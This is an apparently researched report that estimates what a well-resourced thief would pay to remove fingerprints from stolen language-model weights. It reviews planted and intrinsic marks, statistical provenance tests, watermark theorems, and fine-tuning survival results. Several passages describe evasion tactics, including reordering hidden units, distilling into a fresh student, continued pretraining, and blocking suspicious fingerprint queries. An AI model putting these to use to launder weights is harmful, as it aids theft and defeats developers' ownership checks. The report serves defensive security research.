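# What it costs a well-resourced thief to remove fingerprints from stolen AI model weights

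## What a weight thief gets and what a fingerprint check looks for

Model fingerprinting is a way to recognise that one AI model derives from another. It matters mainly to developers of large language models, who spend heavily on training models that are then stored as files a thief can copy. A developer who suspects that a rival's product runs on a stolen copy can compare the two models. A thief who expects this comparison may alter the copy until fingerprint checks no longer link it to its source. This alteration, called laundering, takes computing power, data and time, and it can make the model worse. Whether a well-resourced thief still gains from the theft depends on how much laundering takes and how much it degrades the model.

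### Weights and the training that produces them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a whole text as a product, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it. The weights are the learned numbers the model uses to compute these probabilities. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, fill terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation.

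A model's weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text and code, and after each batch a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using methods such as worked examples and human ratings of the model's answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training techniques as a typically cheap way to make large gains in capability. Developers now get more and more of their improvements from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A thief who steals the finished weights gets the results of both stages.

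Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model's training. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (individual weights) and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four operations more. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs

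6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so its N counts only these active parameters. The file holds all the parameters, so a model with a very large file may have taken much less compute to train than the file's size suggests. The rule also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model has to generate much of the text it learns from.

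Training the 7-billion-parameter example takes just under 10²³ FLOP, the level above which European Commission guidelines class a language model as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates cost by dividing the number of operations by the speed a chip reaches in practice and multiplying by the chip's rental price. It assumes a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which pretraining uses 15 to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. On those assumptions, the example takes 67,000 to 157,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $100,000 to $470,000. A well-resourced actor has little reason to steal a model that cheap. By contrast, for frontier models of 2023, RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly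 $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

### What the theft saves and what stays behind

Even those sums cover only the final training run. A developer first tests ideas in smaller experiments, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists as "derisking runs". It also generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu, writing for the institute, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% for Z.ai, which spent $216 million. Budgets have grown a good deal since. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

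The thief's gain should be measured by what it would have paid to reach the same capability itself, which is less than what the developer paid. Some of the developer's spending went into basic research that no single model embodies. An honest competitor also avoids part of the cost, because it can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the leader's products. For that reason, Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

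The theft also saves time. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo of RAND thought stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, though how long the lead lasts depends on how quickly newer models arrive. Using the weights takes little preparation. According to RAND, a thief needs enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

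Much of what went into making the model stays with the developer, including the training code, the datasets, the records of failed experiments and the know-how of the staff. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, weights give a thief a capability it can deploy at once, whereas knowledge of techniques lets it build further models if it has the compute and engineers. However, weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

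This gap matters for laundering because a thief can run the stolen model without the recipe but needs suitable data to train it further. If the extra training damages what the model learned in post-training, the thief also has to repair the damage with its own methods. Other advanced developers are best able to do that, but they probably also have the least to gain from the theft.

### Marks and checks

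A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model, usually a secret question with an unusual answer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model on such pairs. Each question, or key, is a natural-looking string of 16 tokens, and the answer is a single token that makes sense but that the unmarked model would rarely give (its average probability was 1.4%). The owner later sends the keys to a suspect service and counts the planted answers. One match proves little, but by the paper's bound, an unrelated model would match ten keys out of ten at most about once in 7,000 trials. The researchers fitted 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, without degrading its performance. Having many pairs is useful because each test may reveal its key to whoever runs the suspect service, who can then block that key.

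An intrinsic mark is one that nobody added. Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights keep statistical traces of those numbers and of the path training took. If two developers train on the same text from separate random starts, they end up with different weights, and their models count as independent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests of whether two sets of weights came from separate random initialisations. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models, the tests identified every pair that shared an origin.

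Whether a model counts as "derived" from a stolen one depends on the definition. A company can train a new network to imitate a stolen model's answers, which is known as distillation. The two models are independent if derivation requires a shared initialisation, but *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists unauthorised distillation, along with unauthorised modification, among the things an auditor should detect. A thief who distils a stolen model can therefore evade a test for common origin but still be caught by a test for copied behaviour.

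Checks also differ in the access they require. An open-box check needs the suspect model's weights. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same 200 questions through Llama-2-7B and various suspect models and compared their internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.96 and unrelated models 0.24. A query-only check needs only the model's answers. In *SetPrint* (2026), the tester takes four prompts, makes four misspelled versions of each, and collects ten answers to each of the resulting 20 prompts from both models, or 200 answers per model. The fingerprint is how the answers shift when the spelling changes.

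Both of these examples use intrinsic marks, but planted marks can be designed for either kind of access. The secret questions of Nasery and colleagues need only queries to the model. Xu and colleagues also describe schemes that write identifying bits into the weights for the owner to read back directly.

Open-box checks are more reliable because weights are stable, whereas answers vary from one sample to the next. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes a significant performance gap to this difference. But open-box checks require the suspect model's weights, which are hard for the developer to get when the model runs on someone else's servers. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) assumes that queries first raise suspicion and that a trusted third party then receives both sets of weights for as long as the inquiry lasts. Unless the suspect consents, the second step requires a court or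 regulator with the power to order it.

The kind of mark also affects how well a thief can judge its own success. Researchers publish their tests for intrinsic marks, so a thief can run them on the stolen model and its altered copy to see whether the two still match. It can't run the same check for a planted mark whose keys it has never seen, so a cautious thief may have to spend more than it needs to on removal. Even then, it can't rule out that the model will be identified by a test that the developer keeps private or that somebody invents later.

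### Three laundering routes

In continued pretraining, the thief trains the stolen model further on large amounts of general text or code so that its weights move away from their stolen values. The thief keeps the architecture and most of the capability, and the cost grows with the number of additional training tokens.

In distillation, the thief trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the stolen model, the teacher, and gives others access only to the student. A student that starts from fresh random weights contains none of the stolen ones, but the thief has to pay to train it and to run the teacher, and the student may be weaker than the teacher.

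In architectural conversion, the thief changes the model's structure, for instance by removing parts of it, but reuses some or all of the weights. Reusing weights keeps the cost down, but it also means traces of the source model may survive.

### When a thief needs to launder at all

Paying to remove fingerprints makes sense only if the thief exposes the model to someone able to check it. An intelligence agency that runs stolen weights on its own isolated machines can leave every fingerprint in place and spend nothing on removal. Research on fingerprinting mostly deals with other cases. Xu and colleagues describe a thief who redistributes a leaked model or makes money from it. Nasery and colleagues give each licensed host a differently marked copy and assume that the hosts offer the model to the public.

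How thoroughly a thief must launder the weights depends on how exposed the model will be. A paid service allows only checks that query the model, and its operator can block suspicious questions or shut the service down. Publishing the weights permanently allows every kind of check, including those not yet invented. A private sale falls somewhere in between, depending on what the buyer does with the weights.

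If the original model was never public, only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the original weights or the secret keys, can check a suspect model, because a stranger who downloads it has nothing to compare it with. The developer also has to know which model to test. Some thieves may not mind a match, and a group that publishes stolen weights to embarrass their owner may even welcome one.

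Where the condition holds, laundering takes compute, data and calendar time, and the model loses some capability. Compute is easiest to compare across models as a laundering share, which is the compute a route needs divided by the compute used to train the stolen model. If the thief continues pretraining without changing the architecture, the parameter count cancels out, and the share is the number of extra tokens divided by the number of original tokens. Training the 7-billion-parameter example on another 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a share of 5%. The percentage is smaller when compared with all the developer's spending on research compute. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, 5% of the cost of the final runs is about half a percent of that spending.

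Data means the number and quality of the tokens the thief needs, since poor text can degrade a good model. Calendar time depends on the thief's hardware. If the thief matches the developer's chip count and efficiency, using 5% of the original training compute takes 5% of the original training period. With a tenth of the chips, it takes half the original period, and trial runs add more time. Those weeks or months reduce the lead time, which is how much earlier the thief has a given capability than it would have had without the theft. Lost capability also reduces the lead time, and none remains if the laundered model is no better than what the thief could have built on its own by then.

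## What statistical theory says can and cannot be erased

Whether changing a stolen model erases the evidence depends on what the evidence is. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, a paper from Stanford University, uses the intrinsic marks that random initialisation leaves in the weights. The paper's first test shows most clearly what such evidence can prove, because its rate of false accusations is known exactly.

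### From shuffled copies to a p-value

The test's null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the evidence has to overturn, is that the developer's model and the suspect model came from separate random initialisations. The researchers treat only the initial weights as random. They treat everything else, including the training text and its order, as a fixed procedure that turns initial weights into finished ones.

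To judge whether two sets of weights are suspiciously similar, the developer has to know how much similarity arises by chance. It could retrain its model many times from new random starts and compare each result with the suspect, but that would be too expensive. A symmetry in neural networks makes it unnecessary. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input. The layer adds up their contributions, so swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers.

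Training doesn't depend on the order either. Standard initialisation makes every order of the units equally likely at the start, and common training algorithms treat all units alike, so reordering them before training has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. The developer could therefore just as easily have ended up with a reordered copy of the finished model. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. If the suspect model has a separate origin, the developer's real model should be no more similar to it than the reordered copies are. If the suspect derives from the real model, each of its units still resembles the developer's unit in the same position, and reordering the developer's units destroys that match.

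If the developer makes 99 shuffled copies and measures how similar each of them, and the original, is to the suspect, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the share of the 100 models, counting the original itself, that are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is. It is 5/100 if four copies equal or exceed the original's similarity, and 1/100 if none does. It can't go below 1/100, however closely the original matches the suspect. With T copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), so a p-value of one in a million requires 999,999 copies. When the researchers ran this version with 99 copies, four derivatives of Llama-2-7B all had p-values of 0.01, and four unrelated models had p-values between 0.26 and 0.98.

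A faster version needs no copies. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, and even with ten units it would match the original order only once in 10! = 3,628,800 tries on average. A standard formula for rank correlations converts this measure into a p-value.

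Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of this kind, and each gives its own p-value. The developer could shuffle the units in one layer without touching the others, and the researchers prove from this that the 32 values are independent of each other under the null hypothesis. That allows them to use Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₃₂).

Under the null hypothesis, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 × 32 = 64 degrees of freedom. Suppose every layer gave a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own. X would then be about 147, and the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million. The real derivatives of Llama-2-7B gave combined p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store at full precision. These derivatives included Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750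 billion tokens.

The guarantee against false accusations depends only on how the developer trained its own model, so the developer doesn't have to trust anything the suspect model's owner claims. The training method must treat hidden units alike, and some methods don't, such as one that gives each unit a different learning rate according to its position. Even when the guarantee holds, a thief can evade the exact test by reordering the stolen model's hidden units. This takes almost no compute and doesn't make the model less capable.

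### A test that tolerates reordering

The second test deals with this evasion. In many language models, each hidden unit computes two numbers and multiplies them. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both numbers together, or the products and the model's answers will change. The tester runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by the first number and once by the second. The two pairings agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, and should agree only by chance if they are not.

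The guarantee is not exact, because two models with separate origins might learn similar units from similar data, and their pairings could then agree without any theft. No proof excludes this, so the researchers measured how often it happens by running the test on the 141 unrelated pairs among their 21 models. A true p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of innocent cases, below 0.1 in 10%, and so on, and the results followed this pattern closely. All 69 related pairs scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, so far below the unrelated pairs that the exact threshold for an accusation hardly matters. The results support the claim that false alarms are uncommon. But 141 pairs, many of which share a model, are not enough to show that an unrelated pair would score as low as 10⁻⁶⁰ only once in 10⁶⁰ cases.

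In a harder case for the test, the researchers trained two models on the same dataset with the same open architecture, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The second test gave p-values of 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. None of these would justify an accusation. Although 0.027 is low, four random draws would include a value that low about 10% of the time. However, 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama 2 trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether models trained on identical data come to look more alike later.

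To imitate a determined thief, the researchers took Vicuna-7B, a derivative of Llama-2-7B, and replaced the hidden units of one layer with twice as many new ones. They started the new units from random weights and trained them to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still linked the new layer to Llama-2-7B, with a value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for the first layer and similar results for the other 31. The new layer contained none of the old weights, but training it to imitate the old layer apparently produced similar units. Each trial replaced only one layer, so the trials don't show what would happen if a thief replaced all 32.

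The second test also works when the two models have different numbers of layers or units, because the tester can compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. The researchers traced parts of Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1 this way. If a model lacks the two-number units, the tester first trains a stand-in layer that has them. With this step, a finetuned version of GPT-2 scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ against the original, and three unrelated pairs scored 0.36 to 0.77.

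A match in either test establishes that the two models share an origin, but not how they are related. The suspect may come from the developer's model, the developer's model may come from the suspect, or both may come from a third. A developer whose model was never public would still have to show that its own came first, for example with dated training records.

### Why a student with fresh weights passes

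The null hypothesis concerns only where the weights started, so the researchers explicitly count a student with fresh random weights as independent. A high p-value is correct for such a student and does not indicate whether distillation took place.

The symmetry of hidden units also explains why the exact test can't detect the student. Reordering the teacher's units leaves all its answers unchanged, so the answers contain no information about the order. A student trained only on those answers can't match the real teacher any better than it matches a shuffled copy. Adding more shuffled copies or layers to the test doesn't change this.

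Distillation protects a thief only if the student model starts from fresh weights. DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2, scored 10⁻⁶³ against it in the second test. The researchers list the pair as dependent, which under their definition means that DistilGPT2 did not start from weights of its own. A thief who saves compute by starting the student from pieces of the stolen model loses the protection.

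Ordinary measures of a model's behaviour, which a developer might use instead to catch students, are poor evidence of its origin. CodeLlama is derived from Llama-2-7B, yet by one standard measure its predictions are further from Llama-2-7B's than those of the unrelated first-generation Llama. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure, in which an earlier test of output similarity was applied to two models trained separately on nearly the same text. The two agreed with each other more often than one of them did with its own finetuned version, and the test would have classed them as related with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Models trained on the same text give similar answers, and a court could not tell that similarity from the result of copying.

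### What a model remembers of its training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues get round this problem by testing for the effect of training order, which shared data can't explain. Developers normally shuffle their training text, and a model remembers the passages it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. The tester feeds the suspect model passages from the developer's training data and records the probability it assigns to each one. If later passages tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect carries a trace of that shuffle. If a model has no link to the training run, its probabilities can't depend on the shuffle, even if it trained on the same passages, so this test has an exact p-value too.

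The developer needs a record of the order in which its model was trained on the data. It needs only token probabilities from the suspect model, and these can be estimated from sampled answers. For OLMo-7B, estimates from a single answer to each of 3 million prompts still gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The test works better with a reference model known to be unrelated, because subtracting its predictions removes the effect of some passages being easier to predict than others. This cut the number of queries about tenfold. A thief can't run the test on its own laundered copy unless it also stole the training records.

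The trace is faint, with a correlation between training order and probability that usually lies between 0.001 and 0.1. Chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√n in a sample of n passages. For a correlation r to be three times this noise, the tester needs about 9/r² passages, which is 900 if r is 0.1 and 9 million if r is 0.001.

The test is powerful when it has enough passages. The researchers tried it on 41 derivatives of OLMo and of Pythia, another family of open models, and obtained p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the Pythia derivatives evaded the test, with values above 10⁻⁵, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss (average prediction error) was 4.5 to 5.6, against about 3 for the original models. The test also exposed a labelling error in the Pythia family. The documentation for one widely used model names a version of the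 dataset with duplicates removed, but the test matched the model to the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Further pretraining weakens the trace without necessarily removing it. The final OLMo-7B had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, but a test using 64 million tokens of queries still detected the order of that first pass, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries and reached a p-value of only 10⁻⁴. The original developer did the extra training in both cases. A thief without the original dataset would have to train on different text, which might erase the trace faster or slower.

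None of this takes much money or computing time. At the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model sold by the token, the researchers estimated that a test with 8 million short passages would cost $179.20. If the tester has the suspect's weights, a single A100 chip takes about 75 minutes to process a million passages of 64 tokens through a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Disclosure may be the bigger obstacle, since an outside expert can verify the result only if the developer reveals some of its training data. The researchers suggest using a part that is harmless to publish, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

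The evidence is weaker when the developer can't query the suspect model and has only text that it produced. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data. With 19.2 million tokens of text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. After another 10% of training steps it was 0.044, and after another 43% it was 0.29, which is no evidence. So a laundering share of 10% is enough to weaken this version of the test considerably.

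A more sensitive version needs far less text. The developer retrains the last part of its run several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the suspect model's text fits the original model better than the retrained copies. On toy models with 3 million parameters, 320 tokens of text gave p-values below 0.001. But the test lost its power once the suspect model had been finetuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of the original training data. The retraining would also be expensive for a large model. At GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million, repeating the last 2% of the run would cost about $1.6 million per copy.

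These text-only results matter for distillation because a student model trained on enough of another model's text may pick up any trace of training order in that text, even if the student starts from fresh weights. Such a student would count as derived, since the null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the whole training run. But every derivative in the experiments inherited weights, through finetuning, preference training or averaging the weights of several models, so whether the trace survives distillation remains an open question.

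### Theorems about permanent marks

The traces described so far are intrinsic marks. Theorists have also studied whether a developer could plant a mark that nobody can remove, and have published proofs for and against the possibility.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a watermark can be impossible to remove under certain conditions. The watermark is in the biases of the model's last layer, which are constants that make each token more or less likely. The developer adds a small random number to each bias and keeps the list as a secret key. To check a suspect model, the developer compares its biases with the key or looks in its text for an excess of the tokens whose biases were raised.

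The proof treats the n biases as a point in n-dimensional space. The developer has moved the point a short way in a random direction, and the thief has to undo the move without knowing that direction. When n is large, almost any guess is nearly at right angles to the correct direction, so the thief has to move the point a very long way to get far enough back. The length of the developer's move grows as √n, while the length of the thief's grows as n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the thief's move is about 70 times as long, ignoring constants that could change the ratio. A move that long ruins the model, since the theorem measures lost quality as the distance from the original biases.

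The theorem assumes that a thief who sees the marked biases considers the original biases equally likely to lie in any direction from them. A thief who knew the original biases, or could guess them from an earlier release, could undo the mark without damaging the model. For detection from text, the proof also assumes that the thief changes only the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue that a thief who removed the mark by other changes could use the result to work out a change to the biases, but they leave the formal proof to future work. They also concede that no mark can stop someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model of their own.

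The experiments used OPT, an older family of open models, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The attack added random noise to the biases. With the strongest mark and noise twice as large as the mark, the quality score fell to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for the unmarked model, while the tester still detected the mark at least half the time. That fits the theorem, but random noise is a clumsy attack, and the experiments did not test further training, the obvious choice for a thief with a large budget. The formal guarantee is also weak at realistic settings. For a fairly faint mark, it is useful only for responses with more than roughly 125 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

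The best-known theorem showing that marks can be erased is in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). It concerns marks in a model's individual outputs, such as a hidden preference for certain words in an essay. The attacker makes small random edits and keeps only those that don't lower the quality. After enough edits, the essay is in effect a random draw from all the good essays the edits could produce, and it is no more likely to carry the mark than an essay the model didn't write. The attacker needs a way to judge quality and a source of edits that preserve it often enough. A series of edits must also be able to turn any good essay into any other, and the text must stop depending on the original reasonably fast.

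The running time is proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the edits erase traces of the starting text. It is a hundred thousand times longer if g is 0.999999 than if it is 0.9. There are too many possible texts to compute g. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect indirectly, by editing texts for up to 1,000 steps and having language models guess which of two starting texts each had come from. The guesses were eventually right in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality was unreliable, scoring 77 out of 100 against human ratings. The attacks removed the mark in 26% of cases, and in only about 10% after human reviewers rejected texts that had got worse.

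Zhang and colleagues had reported much better results for the attacker, who pushed three kinds of mark below the usual detection threshold with little loss of quality. However, their quality scores covered only the texts on which the attack had succeeded, and the two teams tested mostly different marks. A text can also lose its mark and still be recognisable as a version of the original, so the perfect guessing record doesn't by itself show that marks survive. Together, the two papers show that we can prove an attack will eventually remove a mark and still know very little about how long it will take.

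The impossibility theorem matters less for stolen weights than its title suggests. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker weaker than the marked model who can only send it prompts, and they treat marks in weights as a separate subject. A thief who has the weights can do more. If the mark comes from the software that picks each token, the thief can remove it at once by running the weights with different software. To extend the theorem to marks in the weights, someone would have to show that a series of small changes can turn a model into any other equally good model, and how quickly. Each step of the attack would also require testing a whole model instead of rereading an essay.

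Neither theorem therefore gives the number of FLOP needed to remove a mark. Christ and colleagues' theorem measures removal by how far the model's biases must change. Changing them by a large amount takes almost no computation, but the thief doesn't know the right direction. Zhang and colleagues' theorem counts edits to a text, and the computation needed per edit is unknown. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) comes closer, because it limits how much computation the remover can do. It proves that for some learning tasks a mark is unremovable if the owner has enough computing power to learn the task and the remover doesn't. But those tasks were constructed mathematically for the proof, and nobody has shown where the corresponding limit would lie for a language model.

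The theorems imply a ceiling of about 100% on the laundering share. A thief who can train an equally good model from scratch escapes every mark in the stolen weights, but has little need to steal them.

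## Experiments on further training: which marks fade and after how many tokens

Training the stolen model a little further is much cheaper than training a replacement from scratch, and researchers who propose a fingerprint usually test whether it survives further training. Some planted marks disappear after a few hours of training on a single chip, while others survive similar training. Intrinsic marks have survived further training on more than a third as many tokens as the original run used.

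### Planted marks after fine-tuning

Three 2026 papers with the same first author, Zhenhua Xu of Zhejiang University, each propose a planted mark and measure how well it survives fine-tuning, a short round of further training that usually consists of questions with good answers. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained models on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. The score is the probability that a planted text gets a closer match than an ordinary text. A model without the mark should score about 50%, and an unmarked Llama-2-7B scored 55%.

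The researchers then fine-tuned the marked models for two epochs, or passes through the data, on each of three public datasets. The marked Llama-2-7B fell from 100% to 69% after Alpaca (52,000 examples), 98% after ShareGPT (6,000) and 62% after Dolly (15,000). Llama-3-8B scored 73 to 81%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 92 to 100%. The 62% is weaker evidence of a surviving mark than it looks, because the unmarked model scored only seven points lower.

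In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a fixed answer that appears only when a question combines a certain style with a hidden cue, such as Shakespearean English with particular word choices. They then fine-tuned separately on 5,000 examples each from Dolly and UltraChat, a collection of longer conversations. On Mistral-7B, the Shakespearean version still worked for 76% of test questions after Dolly and 89% after UltraChat. A version that used programming code as its style worked for 34% after Dolly and 98% after UltraChat. The same mark can therefore fade by very different amounts depending on the dataset, even when the number of examples is the same.

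*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead marks a model by making it forget answers. The researchers chose 100 questions that Mistral-7B answered confidently, then trained it until those answers became extremely unlikely. To test a suspect model, the owner counts how many of the answers are missing. When the researchers fine-tuned the marked model on UltraChat, the answers gradually came back, with 87 of the 100 still missing after 1,000 training steps, 61 after 5,000 and 23 after 20,000. Counting from the text of the replies alone, without token probabilities, gave 82, 55 and 18. After the first 1,000 steps, the number of missing answers halved about every 8,000 to 11,000 steps.

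A mark made of many questions can lose most of them and still identify the model, so a survival rate of 18% does not make the thief safe. ForgetMark set its thresholds so that unmarked models produced almost no false matches. If an unrelated model had an independent 1% chance of failing each of the 100 questions, it would fail 18 or more less than once in 10¹⁶ trials. The real odds are less extreme, because a weak model may fail many of the questions by not knowing the answers.

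All of this fine-tuning is tiny compared with pretraining. Two passes through Alpaca come to 104,000 examples. Even if each one filled 1,024 tokens, which is far longer than most of them are, the run would use about 106 million tokens. As a share of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, that is

(104,000 × 1,024) / (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.005%.

At the chip speeds and prices used earlier for the 7-billion-parameter example, the training would take one chip about four to eight hours and cost $5 to $25. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, reducing the arithmetic by up to about a third. At 16 examples of 1,024 tokens per step, ForgetMark's longest run would total 328 million tokens, or 0.016% of Llama 2's training tokens.

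### Conflicting results for the same mark

These papers also test older marks for comparison, with conflicting results. Instructional Fingerprinting, a scheme from 2024, trains a model to give one fixed answer to strings of rare and unnatural text. The DNF paper found it fully intact after fine-tuning, but the KinGuard paper found that the same kind of training usually removed it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of results. The table gives the percentage of planted answers that survived training on each dataset.

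| Source | Base model | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KinGuard* | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| *KinGuard* | Llama-3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| *KinGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 | – |
| *DNF* | Mistral-7B | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 80 | 80 | 70 | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

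Some of the disagreement may come from the amount of training. The DNF team used 5,000 examples from Dolly, and the KinGuard team used all 15,000 twice. The base model may matter too, since nobody else in the table tested Mistral-7B. Neither explanation accounts for the results on Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning on datasets with the same names, Hong and colleagues found 70 to 80% survival and the KinGuard team found none. The model family doesn't predict the result either, since the mark survived better in Qwen than in Llama in one paper and worse in the other.

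The remaining possible explanation is that some teams planted the mark more firmly than others. A mark that a model has barely learned is easy to remove, and a team testing a rival's scheme has little reason to look for its best settings. The percentages are also coarse. According to the ForgetMark team, the scheme uses only eight questions, so 12.5% means that only one survived.

The two papers by the same group explain durability in opposite ways. *DNF* credits its scheme's survival to rare tokens, which seldom appear in ordinary training text. *KinGuard* argues that memorised question-and-answer pairs are superficial and that further training easily overwrites them. Each explanation fits the results in its own paper but does not predict those in the other.

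The papers do agree about Chain & Hash, which uses ordinary-looking questions and derives each answer from a cryptographic hash. Fine-tuning erased it completely in ten of the eleven tests that the KinGuard and DNF teams ran, and in the eleventh, one answer in ten survived. Natural questions resemble the text a customer would fine-tune on, which probably makes their planted answers easy to overwrite. Unnatural questions are easier to detect. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and by one such measure the questions of Instructional Fingerprinting score 1,048, against 86 for Chain & Hash and 15 for KinGuard. A thief who runs the model as a service can refuse questions with very high scores without having to remove the mark.

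Hong and colleagues report the best survival of any planted mark in these papers. Their own scheme, SimPrint, came through all nine of their fine-tuning tests. It spreads a 64-bit signature over 192 ordinary questions, each with two plausible answers, and edits the model to switch its answer to about half of them. The owner reads the answers in 24 groups of eight. An error-correcting code recovers the signature as long as

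2e + r ≤ 16,

where e is the number of groups that contain a wrong answer and r the number with an unusable one. Up to eight groups can therefore be wrong. A single wrong answer spoils its whole group, so if errors fall at random, the code reaches its limit when about 5% of the answers are wrong.

The researchers saw this limit when they varied how strongly they edited the model. They recovered the signature when 96.9% of the answers were right but not when 90.6% were. At 90.6%, the model still gave 174 correct answers out of 192, while the unmarked model would get about half of the 192 right. An owner who counted matches instead of decoding the signature would therefore still have very strong evidence. The reported success rates can understate how much of a mark is left, whereas KinGuard's 62% overstates it.

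Their tests of the scheme by Nasery and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Llama-3-8B, 88% of the planted answers worked before fine-tuning and 81 to 84% afterwards. On Qwen3-8B, only 10% worked even before fine-tuning, and about 9% afterwards. If the 1.4% chance rate that Nasery and colleagues reported also holds for Qwen, a 9% rate over a few thousand questions would still be conclusive evidence of the fingerprint.

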